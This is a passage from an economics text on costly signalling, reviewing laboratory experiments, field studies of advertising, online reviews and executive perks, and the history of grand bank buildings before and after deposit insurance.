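Kirmani and Rao also report evidence on two signals that should in theory be cheaper than wasteful spending: low introductory prices and warranties. Dawar and Sarvary (1997) found no support for the idea that low introductory prices convey quality. In a 1993 experiment by Boulding and Kirmani, warranties worked as a signal only for firms that already had a good reputation. A new firm might therefore choose expensive advertising over a discount that customers would misread.

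### Sellers who can add quality

Miller and Plott (1985), in *Product Quality Signaling in Experimental Markets*, set up eleven markets in which sellers had goods of two grades, "regular" and "super". The experimenters assigned the grades. Buyers valued supers more but couldn't see the grade before they bought. Sellers could pay to add units of quality, which buyers valued and could see.

Signalling appeared in most of the markets, and some came close to the most efficient signalling equilibrium, in which sellers of supers signal just enough to set themselves apart. But behaviour varied a lot between markets, so the same basic design did not guarantee separation.

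Buyers in these markets valued the signal itself, so it was not money burning. In an invented example, buyers will pay 100 more for a super and 10 for each added unit of quality, which costs the seller of a super 12 and the seller of a regular 30. The seller of a regular loses 20 on each unit, so five units cancel out the gain from passing for a super. The seller of a super loses only 2 on each unit, or 10 in total. If the added units were worthless to buyers, about 3.3 of them would deter imitation, but they would cost the seller of a super 40. If they also cost both sellers the same, as marble does, they could not separate the two at all in this example. Miller and Plott's markets therefore show that people can learn to signal, but with an easier signal than marble.

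Other market experiments looked at sellers' incentive to supply good quality. *Experimental Studies of Markets with Buyers Ignorant of Quality Before Purchase* (1986), a report to the US Federal Trade Commission, found that if sellers could not get a reputation for poor quality, the market ended up with only poor products. A rule requiring truthful advertising or labelling was enough to make sellers build a good reputation, but the need to win repeat purchases was not.

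This fits poorly with models that rely on repeat business, including Klein and Leffler's. But a laboratory session lasts a few hours at most, and their argument fails if everyone knows when trading will end. A bank that expects to be open in thirty years also has far more to lose than a student with an hour left to play, and a laboratory can't easily reproduce stakes that large.

### Words or burned money

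De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Money talks?*, tested pure money burning in the game that the supplier and the shop played earlier. In each round, an adviser learned a number *t* between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. The adviser sent a message between 0 and 10 and could also burn up to 100 points. A decision-maker saw the message and the amount burned, but not *t*, and chose an action *a* between 0 and 10. Their earnings in points were:

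adviser: 60 − (*a* − *t* − *b*)² − points burned

decision-maker: 60 − (*a* − *t*)²

The decision-maker wanted the action to match *t*, while the adviser wanted it to be higher than *t* by *b*. This conflict of interest, *b*, was 1, 2 or 4. The version with *b* = 1 is the supplier's game with *x* = 0.1, on a scale ten times as large.

Sixty people played each version for 45 rounds, and another 40 played a variant. Participants kept the same role throughout and changed partners between rounds. A hundred points were worth €1.20, and they earned about €32 on average.

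An adviser who wanted to reveal *t* exactly by burning money would have to burn 2*bt*, which averages 10*b*. The next table compares this amount with what happened in the last 20 rounds. Its averages for burned money are upper limits calculated from the published statistics.

| Conflict *b* | Average burned under full separation | Average burned in the experiment | Advisers burning anything when *t* was above 7.5 | Advisers burning anything when *t* was below 2.5 |
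|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | at most 0.3 | 31% | 2% |
| 2 | 20 | at most 3 | 38% | 19% |
| 4 | 40 | at most 5 | 42% | 14% |

Advisers never came close to full separation by burning money. With *b* = 1, those with numbers above 7.5 should have burned between 15 and 20 points, but none burned more than 5. Some advisers with low numbers imitated those with high numbers, mostly by burning small sums.

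Advisers mainly used words, which worked better than standard theory predicts. They exaggerated, and decision-makers took this into account. The correlation between *t* and the action was 0.93, 0.68 and 0.30 in the three versions. If nobody burned money or minded lying, the most informative equilibrium would give correlations of 0.80, 0.53 and 0.

De Haan and colleagues compared several models and found that Kartik's model of lying costs fitted best, even though it leaves out burned money. The estimated cost of lying was lower when the conflict of interest was larger.

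Advisers burned money when their messages could not set them apart. An adviser with a *t* of 9 could not exaggerate much on a scale that stopped at 10, and many advisers with lower numbers also claimed to be near the top. On average, advisers with numbers above 7.5 earned a little more in the rounds when they burned money (for example, 39.8 points instead of 35.8 with *b* = 2), while those with lower numbers earned less.

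Decision-makers trusted messages more when the adviser burned money. With *b* = 1, advisers who sent a message above 9 and burned nothing exaggerated by about 1.6 on average, and decision-makers discounted their messages by about 1.5. Each point burned was associated with about 0.5 less exaggeration, and decision-makers reduced their discount by about the same amount. With *b* = 4, each point burned was associated with 0.15 less exaggeration, but decision-makers reduced their discount by only 0.09, so they responded too little to burned money.

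The advisers might have burned so little because they didn't understand how burning money could help them. De Haan and colleagues checked this with the other 40 people, who played with *b* = 1 and could not send messages in the first 20 rounds. These advisers did communicate by burning money. In rounds 11 to 20, they burned about 1.1 more points for each unit increase in *t*, compared with 2 in the separating equilibrium. Once they could send messages, this figure soon fell to about 0.1, and was close to zero by the end.

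Waste in the money-only rounds was roughly half the predicted amount. One possible reason is that small deviations barely changed advisers' earnings. If spending rose by 1.1 per unit of *t* and decision-makers could infer *t* perfectly from it, an adviser's best deception would be to pose as a type 0.45 higher, which would gain about 0.2 points, or a quarter of a euro cent. Few people would notice so small a gain, so spending could stay low and still reveal the adviser's type. A bank would presumably notice if spending a little more on marble could win it millions in deposits.

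The game is a poor guide to fraud for other reasons too. Advisers burned only their own earnings and had no access to anyone else's money, so *s* was 1 and *D* was zero in the notation used for theft and borrowed money. Unlike a shaky bank, they wanted to exaggerate only up to a point. A professional fraudster may also be less reluctant to lie than the students were.

### Which equilibrium people learn to play

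Experimenters have also tested the rules that theorists use to choose between equilibria. Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt (1992) used a version of Spence's job market with more than one pooling equilibrium, only some of which satisfied the intuitive criterion. In a follow-up, *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games* (1993), they changed the payoffs without changing the set of equilibria. Under the criterion, the outcome should have been the same each time, but with some payoffs the equilibrium that fails the criterion turned up more often.

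Brandts and Holt's explanation was that people form beliefs from what they see in the early rounds. An invented example shows how this could happen. Most designers are good, so participants trust any designer if all types act alike. The payoffs are:

| | Plain, trusted | Plain, distrusted | Marble, trusted | Marble, distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good designer | 60 | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| Poor designer | 60 | 0 | 50 | 30 |

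In one equilibrium, every designer stays plain because participants would distrust marble. This equilibrium fails the intuitive criterion. A poor designer gets 60 by staying plain and could never get more than 50 with marble, so participants should conclude that anyone who buys marble is good. Another equilibrium, in which every designer buys marble, passes the criterion.

Suppose that nobody knows at first how participants will respond, so designers treat trust and distrust as equally likely. A good designer expects 50 from staying plain and 40 from marble, so it stays plain. A poor designer expects 30 from staying plain and 40 from marble, so it buys marble. Participants see that marble comes from poor designers and stop trusting it. The poor designers then switch to plain, so all designers stay plain, which is the equilibrium that theorists reject. Participants never learn that good designers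 would have preferred marble if participants had trusted it.

If a distrusted designer without marble earned 0 as the good type and 30 as the poor type, the first choices would be reversed. Participants would learn to trust marble, the poor designers would copy it, and both types would end up using it. These two payoffs determine which equilibrium people reach, even though nobody earns them in either equilibrium.

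*Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* compares Brandts and Holt's account with a more general model of learning. Their account correctly predicted which way players would switch, but the general model better predicted how quickly they switched.

Other results fit the theory better. *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games* (1994) tested increasingly strict rules in different games. Subjects tended to choose the equilibrium that passed the stricter rule, up to a rule called divinity, which is somewhat stricter than the intuitive criterion. So people often behave as the intuitive criterion predicts, but they may learn to do so through experience, and different early experience can lead them to behave differently.

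*Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* is the experiment most relevant to the dispute over rare poor types. Firms knew more than investors about their own value and could buy a signal that only wasted money. The reasoning behind the intuitive criterion often predicted poorly when another equilibrium was better for some players and worse for none. Investors based their bids mainly on what they learned from firms' earlier signalling choices. The outcome seemed to depend on how much a more valuable firm could earn by deviating and signalling successfully.

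In the restaurant example, this gain depends on how common good restaurants are. Suppose nobody buys luxuries. A good restaurant that proved its quality as cheaply as possible would raise its earnings from 192 to about 196 if 95% of restaurants are good, and from 104 to about 152 if only 40% are. The intuitive criterion rules out pooling in both cases. But if restaurants behaved like the firms in the experiment, pooling would be much more likely to last when 95% are good, because a good restaurant would gain only about 4 by buying a chandelier.

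## Field and market evidence

Laboratory subjects mostly judge firms that an experimenter has invented. Field studies use real firms, whose quality may have influenced their spending, but ordinary sales data mix three effects of advertising. An advertisement lets people know that a product exists, tells them something about it, and shows that the seller paid to advertise. Only the third effect is a signal in the sense used in the models.

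### Restaurants that paid for a listing

Sahni and Nair (2020), in *Does Advertising Serve as a Signal?*, separated the signal from advertising's other effects with an experiment on Zomato, a restaurant search and review platform. For seven weeks in 2014, Zomato's Android app randomly assigned users in 13 Asian cities to three groups. One group saw only ordinary search results. The other two, about 220,000 users in all, also saw listings for restaurants that advertised on the platform. The app labelled these listings as advertisements for one of the two groups and displayed them like ordinary search results for the other.

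Users saw the same restaurant in the same position with the same ratings, whether or not the listing carried the advertisement label. The two groups differed only in whether they knew the listing was an advertisement, so any difference in their behaviour measures the effect of that knowledge.

The experiment included 622 restaurants, all of which had already bought advertising on Zomato's website for the same kind of search, and gave them extra exposure on the app for free. If Sahni and Nair had picked restaurants at random, users would have seen advertisements for places that would never have paid for one, and any link between advertising and quality would have broken down during the experiment. The analysis used only each user's first encounter with an advertiser, because a labelled advertisement might change what the user searched for next.

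| Group | Users | Chance of visiting the advertiser's page | Chance of calling the advertiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advertisements | 44,233 | 0.83% | 0.030% |
| Advertisement without a label | 44,637 | 1.10% | 0.031% |
| Advertisement with a label | 177,105 | 1.18% | 0.055% |

The label raised calls by 77%. By Sahni and Nair's estimate, an average advertiser gained about as much from it as from moving up two deciles in the local ranking by number of ratings. But there were only around 20 calls in the group without labels. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase, but the standard errors are consistent with an increase of anywhere from roughly 20% to 170%.

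The label raised calls more than page visits, which rose only slightly, and that rise could be due to chance. If the label had worked simply by catching the eye, visits should have risen at least as much as calls. An unlabelled listing brought a third more visits than no advertisement but no more calls. The platform also drew a bold outline around the labelled listing for some users, which made no detectable difference. People who saw the label seem to have looked at the restaurant's page about as often as others did but liked what they found there more.

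A signal should matter most to people who know least about what they are choosing. Among the about 5,000 users who searched in a city other than their usual one, the label raised page visits from 0.71% to 1.73%, while visits by other users hardly changed. The out-of-town users made only four calls in total, so the experiment can't show whether the label made them more likely to call. Restaurants with few ratings also gained more calls from the label than restaurants with many. Newer restaurants should have gained more too, but the data show no clear effect of age.

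### Did the users draw the right conclusion?

Users who trusted the advertisers seem to have been right. Restaurants with better ratings advertised more, and so did newer and more expensive ones. But users could already see the ratings, so this doesn't show that they learned anything new from the advertising. Sahni and Nair therefore took 200 restaurants that had advertised during the experiment and 200 that had not, looked them up two years later, and found 283 of the 400. On Zomato's five-point scale, the advertisers' ratings were on average 0.41 points higher than the non-advertisers', and 0.18 points higher than those of non-advertisers that had started with the same rating.

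The second figure is what a signalling model predicts, because it suggests that advertisers had some quality that their ratings did not yet show. But other explanations are possible. For example, ambitious owners might both advertise their restaurant and improve its cooking, in which case the advertisement would reveal their plans more than the restaurant's quality at the time.

The label also shifted calls towards restaurants with better ratings and towards those with fewer ratings, which suggests that users tried good places they might otherwise have thought too risky. The total number of calls did not detectably change, so some of the advertisers' new customers may have come from other restaurants, like the visitors in the earlier example who would otherwise have eaten next door.

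Zomato had a financial reason to disclose who had paid. Sahni and Nair estimated that labelling ads would increase its advertising revenue by about $2.7 million a year.

### What the label can't settle

Sahni and Nair could observe calls but not sales. To check why people called, they listened to 1,033 recorded calls to 28 advertisers from 2010. About 81% of the audible ones were to order food, book a table or make some other purchase. The label also raised calls among people searching for home delivery, who would normally call to buy. Calls are therefore a reasonable stand-in for demand, but they don't show how much people spent or whether they enjoyed the meal.

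The comparison may also understate the signal's effect. Users who saw no label probably assumed that Zomato had recommended the restaurant on its merits. Calls rose even though the label removed this apparent recommendation by showing that the restaurant had paid.

The label helped well-rated restaurants most. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that unlabelled advertisements put people off because they looked like poor search results, and that the label helped by explaining why an unsuitable restaurant was on the list. If that were so, the label should have helped badly rated restaurants most.

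It is less clear what users inferred from the label. They might have expected better food, lower prices or a restaurant closer to their tastes, and the experiment can't distinguish between these. All three fit Nelson's account of advertising, but only the first fits the later models of money burning. Users also saw that the restaurant had paid but not how much, so the experiment doesn't test whether people trust a restaurant more when it spends more.

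The models also predict that advertising should be less convincing from a restaurant whose customers never return, like the motorway restaurant. Sahni and Nair wanted to test this with restaurants near tourist sights but could not identify enough of them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people treat paid advertising as a favourable sign, but it does not show that repeat business makes the sign reliable.

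### Advertising budgets and quality ratings

Most of the older field evidence consists of correlations between how much firms advertise and how good their products are. *Quality, Price, Advertising and Published Quality Ratings* (Archibald, Haulman and Moody, 1983) studied 178 running shoes. Advertising had little correlation with quality until a magazine published its ratings of the shoes, after which the makers of better shoes advertised more.

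*Brands' Quality Levels, Prices and Advertising Outlays* (Caves and Greene, 1996) compared brands within 196 product categories, using quality ratings from the American magazine *Consumer Reports*. It generally found no correlation between quality and advertising, but better brands did advertise more in categories where buyers can choose well by shopping around or relying on experience.

Tellis and Fornell (1988), in *Advertising and Quality Over the Product Life Cycle*, found a more favourable result among 749 businesses in many industries. Businesses with better products generally advertised more, especially later in a product's life. But the businesses' own managers scored quality, and a manager who spends heavily on promoting a product may also rate it highly.

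Even a strong correlation between advertising and quality would not prove that advertising is a signal. Suppose an advertisement costs 15 and brings a restaurant ten visitors who had never heard of it. Each visitor is worth 2 to a good restaurant, because they come back, and 1 to a poor one. The advertisement earns a good restaurant 20 and a poor one 10, so only the good one advertises. Advertising and quality would then correlate perfectly, even if every visitor came only because they had learned that the restaurant existed.

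A lack of correlation between spending and quality also doesn't show that sellers aren't signalling. In the models, a good seller may rely on price alone, rivals waste the most when the quality gap is moderate, and the very best sellers may avoid a signal that middling ones use. A researcher who pooled such markets could find no correlation even if buyers in each one interpreted the signals correctly.

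Testing the theory also requires measuring something about quality that the firm knows and buyers don't. But buyers can read public ratings too, which reduces their need for a signal. For running shoes, advertising became related to quality only when buyers could look the quality up, so the makers of highly rated shoes may simply have been publicising their ratings.

Caves and Greene's exceptions are ambiguous for a similar reason. If buyers can judge a product by shopping around, advertisements may just tell them things they can check. But if they judge it by experience, good sellers win more repeat business, which allows wasteful advertising to work as a signal.

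### Advertising over a product's life

Some researchers have looked instead at how advertising changes as a product gets older, but the models make conflicting predictions about this.

| Explanation | Expected advertising for a good product |
|---|---|
| Signalling, if one use reveals the quality | High at launch, then falls |
| Signalling, if one use gives only a rough idea of the quality | Rises after launch |
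| Signalling, if people see only some of the advertisements | Continues over time |
| Telling people about a new product | High at launch, then falls |

The first pattern comes from Milgrom and Roberts's model, the second from Horstmann and MacDonald's and the third from Hertzendorf's. Heavy advertising at launch would fit Milgrom and Roberts's model and the fourth explanation, which involves no signalling, equally well. Changes in competition or in the price of advertising could also produce any of these patterns.

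Horstmann and MacDonald (2003), in *Is Advertising a Signal of Product Quality?*, examined compact disc players sold between 1983 and 1992. Advertising for a player rose after its launch, the opposite of what Milgrom and Roberts's model predicts. This rise fits Horstmann and MacDonald's own earlier model, but that model also predicts a rising price, and the players' prices fell from the start. Cheaper electronics might explain the falling prices, but neither model accounts for the data without an added assumption of this kind.

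Tellis and Fornell's finding also fits poorly with Milgrom and Roberts's prediction, because the link between advertising and quality was stronger for mature products, which buyers already know. On Zomato, new restaurants advertised more than old ones, and among restaurants of the same age, those with better ratings advertised more. This seems closer to the prediction, but Sahni and Nair compared restaurants of different ages at one moment rather than following them over time. New restaurants also have more need to make themselves known, which could explain why they advertised more.

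These studies show that the most heavily advertised product is not always the best. They are otherwise weak evidence about signalling, because some version of the theory could explain almost any pattern. The Zomato experiment is much stronger evidence because it changed only what people knew about who had paid.

### Paying customers for honest reviews

A platform can also create a signal for its sellers to use. Li, Tadelis and Zhou (2020), in *Buying reputation as a signal of quality*, studied one on Taobao, a large Chinese online marketplace, where sellers could offer buyers a reward for reviewing an item. The platform paid the reward for any review it judged informative enough, whether positive or negative.

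Honest reviews help good sellers and hurt poor ones. Suppose a seller earns 1 from each buyer who trusts it and nothing from those who don't. Without reviews, a poor seller that passed for good might fool 100 buyers before others learned of its quality, so a signal would have to cost 100 to deter it. If rewards bring in honest reviews after ten sales, the poor seller can fool only ten buyers. Spending 10 on rewards is then enough to deter it, while a good seller can keep selling to buyers who have read the reviews.

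Unlike money spent on marble, the reward goes to customers, who provide useful information in return. That information reduces what a poor seller can gain by imitating a good one.

Signalling theory predicts that sellers of good products will offer rewards, especially before they have a reputation. The data confirmed both predictions. Items with rewards were of higher quality, and their sales were about 36% higher.

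This signal depends on the platform's rules. If sellers could decide which reviews to reward, a poor seller could pay for praise, and the reward would attract the sellers it was supposed to deter. Without the platform's help, sellers would also find it hard to promise to pay customers for damaging reviews.

Sellers chose whether to offer rewards, so the 36% is weaker evidence than the result from Zomato's random assignment. A seller who starts offering rewards may improve the item's photographs or delivery at the same time. Some buyers may also have treated the reward as a discount, so the extra sales may have come partly from trust and partly from a lower effective price.

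All sellers may also offer rewards. Li (2010) had earlier modelled a similar scheme for online auctions and found a pooling equilibrium in which both good and bad sellers do so. Buyers then learn nothing about quality from the offer, but they can still identify good sellers from the reviews, and the scheme gives bad sellers a reason to improve. A platform can therefore benefit from such rewards even if they don't signal quality.

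New technology can destroy a signal by making it easy to produce. On Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short jobs, workers apply with a written proposal and a price. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies coding jobs posted between 2021 and July 2024, and scores proposals mainly by how closely the worker had tailored them to the job. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, more closely tailored proposals took longer to write, and workers who sent them were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Raising the score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26. From late March 2024 onwards, the same improvement was worth only about $15, and the score no longer predicted how well the job would go. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took less time scored higher.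 Galdin and Silbert also estimated a model of the earlier market and simulated what would happen if proposals revealed nothing. Employers in the simulation hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The writing tools made tailored proposals easier for everyone to produce, and they also seem to have removed most of the abler workers' advantage in producing them.

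### Company aircraft

The evidence so far concerns advertising, reviews and proposals, which can all inform people directly. There is less data on luxury itself. The best-known study, *Flights of fancy* (Yermack, 2006), covers American companies that let their chief executives use company aircraft for private trips. The participants here are the shareholders, who decide whether to own shares in a company the chief executive runs.

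Yermack studied 237 large companies and their 485 chief executives from 1993 to 2002. Private flights were by far the executives' most expensive perk. When companies first disclosed these flights, their share prices fell by an average of 1.1%. These companies' shares then returned over 4% a year less than comparable investments, after allowing for risk, company size and other factors.

Investors took the news of private flights as a bad sign. If the flights had signalled a good company, the share price should have risen. Investors also seem to have underestimated how bad the news was, since the shares went on doing poorly. The flights were therefore informative, but unlike the chandelier in the separating equilibrium, they suggested low quality.

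The companies did not behave as if they were trying to signal, either. A signal has to be visible, but they disclosed the flights because American securities rules required it. The rules applied only if an executive's perks exceeded a threshold, generally $50,000 a year, and a company had to list a perk separately only if it made up more than a quarter of the total. Yermack noticed several ways a company could keep heavy private use of its aircraft out of the published figures, which a company trying to impress its shareholders with the flights would not have needed.

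The chief executives might have been trying to impress someone else, such as employees or business partners. The flights would still be a signal, but other shareholders would be paying nearly all of their cost. The typical chief executive owned about 0.4% of the company's shares, and so bore about $4 of every $1,000 the company spent on private flights. A luxury bought by the company could still separate good managers from poor ones, but it would have to cost about 250 times as much as one they paid for themselves.

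Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that perks can be a form of pay, because a board can reduce an executive's salary to offset them. Private flights would then be neither waste nor theft. Yermack found almost no sign of such an offset. An extra $1,000 in perks was associated with a reduction of about eight cents in other pay, which was not statistically significant.

Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued in 1976 that a manager who owns less of a company bears less of the cost of its perks, and so takes more of them at the other owners' expense. Yermack's data do not support this explanation either, at least in its simple form, because executives with smaller shareholdings did not use the aircraft more. Belonging to a golf club far from the company's headquarters was a much better predictor of aircraft use.

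The executives' taste for golf can't explain why the shares did so badly, though it might explain who used the aircraft. The median company in the sample was worth close to $8 billion, so a shortfall of 4% comes to over $300 million a year, far more than anyone could spend on private flights. The flights must have accompanied something more expensive. Yermack suggests that executives who take large perks may work less hard or tolerate inefficiency, and finds some evidence of inefficiency. Generous perks may also be a sign of a weak board that fails to control other spending.

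Outright misuse does occur. At the 2004 fraud trial over the cable company Adelphia, prosecutors alleged that its founder had sent a company plane to deliver a Christmas tree to his daughter, then sent a second tree the same way because the first was unsuitable. The executives in Yermack's sample were not necessarily stealing, since their companies disclosed the flights and boards could have stopped them. The figures fit poor oversight better than either signalling or theft.

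Yermack's data are observational, so companies that allow private flights may differ from others in ways his controls missed. The sample consists of firms that were still among America's 500 largest in 2002, so it leaves out any that collapsed or shrank before then. Because of the disclosure rules, some companies that appear to have no private flights probably did have them, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were.

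The results also don't apply to all use of company aircraft. At least 78% of the companies in the sample had planes, and a plane can save time or take managers to places that airlines don't serve. Lee, Lowry and Shu (2018) found in *Are all perks solely perks?* that business flights on company jets improve firms' performance, apparently because they help managers gather information and monitor operations. Rajan and Wulf argue more broadly that treating perks simply as managerial excess is wrong.

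They also describe two companies that an outsider would have misjudged by treating a private jet as a sign of prosperity. NorthWestern, an American utility that was short of cash and had suspended its dividend, planned to spend $450,000 on a jet for its new chief executive in 2003. The head of AstraZeneca, a far richer drug company, proudly took scheduled flights.

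## Case reports: bank buildings and a fraudulent bank

The marble bank in earlier sections was invented, but British and American banks did put up monumental buildings for about a century, and some writers explain them as signals. *Why banks probably shouldn't be afraid of fintech firms, but depositors should* (2019), an economics blog post, gives a simple version of this explanation. Early depositors could not tell an honest banker from a crook who would run off with their money. A big stone building was expensive for both, but an honest banker could use it for decades, while a crook would have to abandon it when he moved to the next town. The post concludes that only honest bankers had such buildings, which would make this a separating equilibrium.

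Suppose a stone building costs 100 more than a plain one, and the trust it earns adds 10 a year in profit. An honest banker who stays for 30 years gains 300, ignoring interest. A crook who leaves after a year gains 10, plus any extra deposits the building attracted. If those deposits come to 60, the building works as a bond against cheating only if the crook can recover less than 30% of the extra cost by selling it.

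If the extra deposits came to more than 290, no building would separate the honest banker from the crook, because the crook would gain more from trust. This is a serious problem for banks. Woodward (1988), in *A Transaction Cost Analysis of Banking Activity and Deposit Insurance*, puts American banks' capital before deposit insurance at roughly 25% of their assets. Most of the other 75% would have been depositors' money, and a crook who could take it all would lose little by comparison if he had to abandon the building.

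### Who pays for the columns

Bad loans can also make a bank unsound, without any theft. Its owners may then bear little of the cost of a new building. Suppose a bank reports assets of 100, owes depositors 75 and has 25 in owners' capital. It spends 5 on ornament that it can't resell.

| Hidden losses on loans | Ornament paid for by owners | Ornament paid for by depositors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
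| 22 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 | 0 | 5 |

Ornament costs a bank's owners least when the bank is in the worst condition, so they are spending other people's money when the cost ought to deter them. Even an unprofitable bank almost always has enough cash flow to build, as Frandsen and McGoun (2020) point out in *The Barriers of Banking*.

The table assumes that the owners can lose only what they have invested. Woodward notes that banks were among the last firms to limit their owners' liability, and that many shareholders had to pay more after their banks failed in the Great Depression. Depositors therefore cared how rich the owners were. A marble hall could be useful evidence of that wealth, although the money spent on the marble was no longer available to repay anyone.

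### What banks built, and how many failed

The Greenwich Savings Bank in New York, built in 1924, has solid limestone columns 40 feet high and five feet thick. In CBS News' *Pillars of commerce*, the architect and historian Charles Belfoure says that even the tiniest American towns had ornate classical banks. Banks displayed their vaults, and a vault might account for a tenth of a building's cost.

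Some of these grand buildings cost less than they appeared to. SAH Archipedia's *State Bank Building* describes a Wisconsin bank from 1914 that has colossal columns and a pediment but is a two-storey brick building with a terracotta front. According to the entry, bankers across the country put up such buildings to calm a public that had lost deposits in the panics of 1893 and 1907.

The dates do not always support that motive. CBS News describes the Bowery Savings Bank in New York as a monument built only a year after the panic of 1893. But Forgotten Chicago's *Outlying Banks, 1893-1933* dates the design to 1892, so that panic can't have prompted it, though earlier ones might have.

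Chicago has the best figures because Illinois law allowed each bank only one location, which led to hundreds of neighbourhood banks. Forgotten Chicago counts 337 of them outside the city centre in 1929. Only 197 survived through June 1931, although mergers account for some of the losses. Of 318 banks founded in the city between 1921 and 1935, 263 had disappeared through failure or merger by 1938.

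The West Town State Bank moved from a two-storey building to a new nine-storey one across the road in May 1930, and failed in June 1931. It had planned and financed the new building before the stock market crash of 1929. The building therefore showed at most how sound the bank had been before the crash, but depositors needed to know whether the bank could survive the aftermath.

These failures refute the claim that only sound banks had grand buildings. The critic Brendan Gill made the stronger claim that a bank, sound or unsound, "took care to put up what was literally a good front" (quoted in Paletta 2021, *The Architecture of Accessibility*). Gill's claim describes pooling, but the record is also consistent with partial pooling, in which grand banks fail often and plain ones fail more often. If 40% of the grand banks and 60% of the plain ones had failed, a depositor would have been right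 to prefer a grand bank. The Chicago totals do not divide the banks by type of building, so they can't distinguish pooling from partial pooling.

There is some reason to expect that the grand banks were the better ones. Many Chicago banks began in rented shopfronts and built only after they had prospered, so a purpose-built bank was evidence of past success whether or not its directors had thought about signalling.

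The tallest buildings may have been the weakest signals, because their owners expected to recover part of the cost through rent. Sheridan Trust & Savings had a thirteen-storey building and, like other "office banks", occupied part of it and rented out the rest. National banks could own no property except their own premises, so a tall headquarters was also their only way to invest in real estate. The National Provincial Bank of England came closer to pure waste in the 1860s, when it built a single-storey banking hall on a prime site in the City of London instead of adding offices to rent out.

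Whether a reassuring building is wasteful depends partly on why banks fail. *Bank Failures* (2026) describes a long debate between two explanations. In one, depositors who fear a failure all withdraw at once and bring down a bank that could have paid them. In the other, the bank has already lost the money on bad loans. If panic can destroy a solvent bank, a building that keeps depositors calm makes the bank safer and so improves what it offers. If bad loans are the cause, the building only persuades depositors to leave their money in too long.

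### Other reasons to build in stone

The risk of robbery explains a bank's thick walls and vault, but not its pediment. It also explains little of the expense if the vault took only a tenth of the budget.

Fashion better explains the banks' classical style. The 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago popularised it, and builders used it for railway stations, government buildings and cinemas as well as banks. But banks spent more on their buildings than their neighbours did. Sumner (2009), in *Bank Architecture, Financial Architecture*, observes that the 1921 savings bank in Watertown, near Boston, was impressive even for a commercial building of its time, and suggests that it had to awe people into trusting it with their life savings.

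Frandsen and McGoun prefer an explanation based on status. They argue that small-town banks had little or no competition and that everyone already knew who had the money, so a bank didn't need columns to advertise. Other profitable local firms could have afforded columns but didn't build them. In their view, banks chose columns to present themselves as the heads of the local business community. The argument about competition is weaker than it looks, because people could still keep their cash at home, and even the only bank in town might have needed columns to persuade them to deposit it.

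Frandsen and McGoun also think the buildings kept out people who did not know how to behave in a bank. This would be screening rather than signalling, with customers bearing the cost. Paletta quotes a 1945 article in *Architectural Record* describing how customers used to buy a new hat before an appointment with a bank's vice-president.

Barnes and Newton (2019), in *Symbolism in bank marketing and architecture*, treat the National Provincial's headquarters as branding. The bank was a latecomer to London. It adopted its rivals' grand style to appear their equal, and used sculpture to advertise its distinctive feature, a nationwide branch network. Barnes and Newton argue that newcomers who copy their rivals' symbols cancel the advantage those symbols gave. Such copying turns a separating signal into a pooling one, although the bank wanted to look different as well as financially sound.

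Their article also reports that private banks of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries had restrained fronts, while monumental headquarters arrived from the 1830s with the joint-stock banks, which had many shareholders. This contrast fits signalling, because a new company had to spend money to establish the kind of reputation an old family bank already had. But the two kinds of bank also served different customers, and the wealthy clients of private banks may have preferred discretion.

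Each explanation leads to different expectations, which researchers could check against building costs and bank records:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Signalling soundness | Among banks of the same age and size, those that spent more on display failed less often and attracted more deposits |
| Protection from robbery | Spending rose with the cash on the premises and went on walls and vaults |
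| Fashion | Banks changed style when other buildings did, whether or not their deposits were insured |
| Local status | Spending followed the wealth of the owners and the town, not depositors' fears |
| Screening customers | Banks that wanted small depositors built plainly |

### After deposit insurance

About 500 US banks failed each year in the prosperous 1920s, and more than 5,000 failed in the first four years of the Depression (Gordon 2019, *A New Kind of Branch Bank*). In 1933 the United States created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to repay depositors if their bank failed. Gordon argues that this insurance ended bank runs and with them the need for solid, conservative buildings. In 1954 Manufacturers Trust opened a branch on Fifth Avenue in New York with 13,000 square feet of glass walls.

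Signalling theory gives good reason to expect such a change. The FDIC can give depositors the guarantee that a bank can't credibly offer on its own. An insured depositor then gains almost nothing by knowing whether the bank is sound, so the bank gains almost nothing by proving it. *Agency Costs and Unregulated Banks* (England 1988) noted that bankers rarely discussed their banks' stability with customers and just reminded them that the government insured their deposits. The Atlanta Fed made a similar observation in 2024 about eleven branches near its writer's home. Their furnishings appealed to different customers, such as students or wealthy retirees, but every branch displayed the insurance sign.

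The timing doesn't fully fit Gordon's account. The Philadelphia Saving Fund Society opened a modernist skyscraper in 1932, the year before the FDIC was created. Its president was considering branches as early as 1924, and the architect George Howe designed two that PhillyHistory calls "polite, quiet little buildings". This was the city's favourite savings bank, so perhaps it could look modest without worrying savers, like the high types in the countersignalling model who don't mention their good grades. Even so, the case shows that an uninsured bank could attract savers without a temple-like building.

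Some banks also kept the classical style after they no longer needed it to reassure depositors. Forgotten Chicago reports that many American banks of the 1930s used a simplified version of it. Chicago built no new neighbourhood banks between 1930 and about 1945, and by then architects had turned to modernism. Comparing Chicago's banks before and after deposit insurance therefore also means comparing them before and after the Depression, the war and modernism.

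Paletta lists further causes: steel frames had made glass walls possible, and bankers had begun to worry that classical halls intimidated people on modest incomes. Frandsen and McGoun had earlier hypothesised that customers had stopped thinking of money as coins for a bank to guard and now saw it as account entries for the bank to put to work. Any of these could have produced the glass branch without deposit insurance. Manufacturers Trust also still used display, placing a 30-ton vault just inside the window.

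A better test would use places where insurance and fashion changed at different times. Several American states insured deposits before 1933, and other countries began much later. Canada would be a useful comparison because, according to Sumner, its banks had branches nationwide and none failed in the Depression. If Canadian bank buildings were just as grand, fear of failure was probably not the main reason for the grandeur. Insurance limits offer another test. If signalling mattered, banks that courted depositors with balances above the limit should have kept their grand buildings longest.

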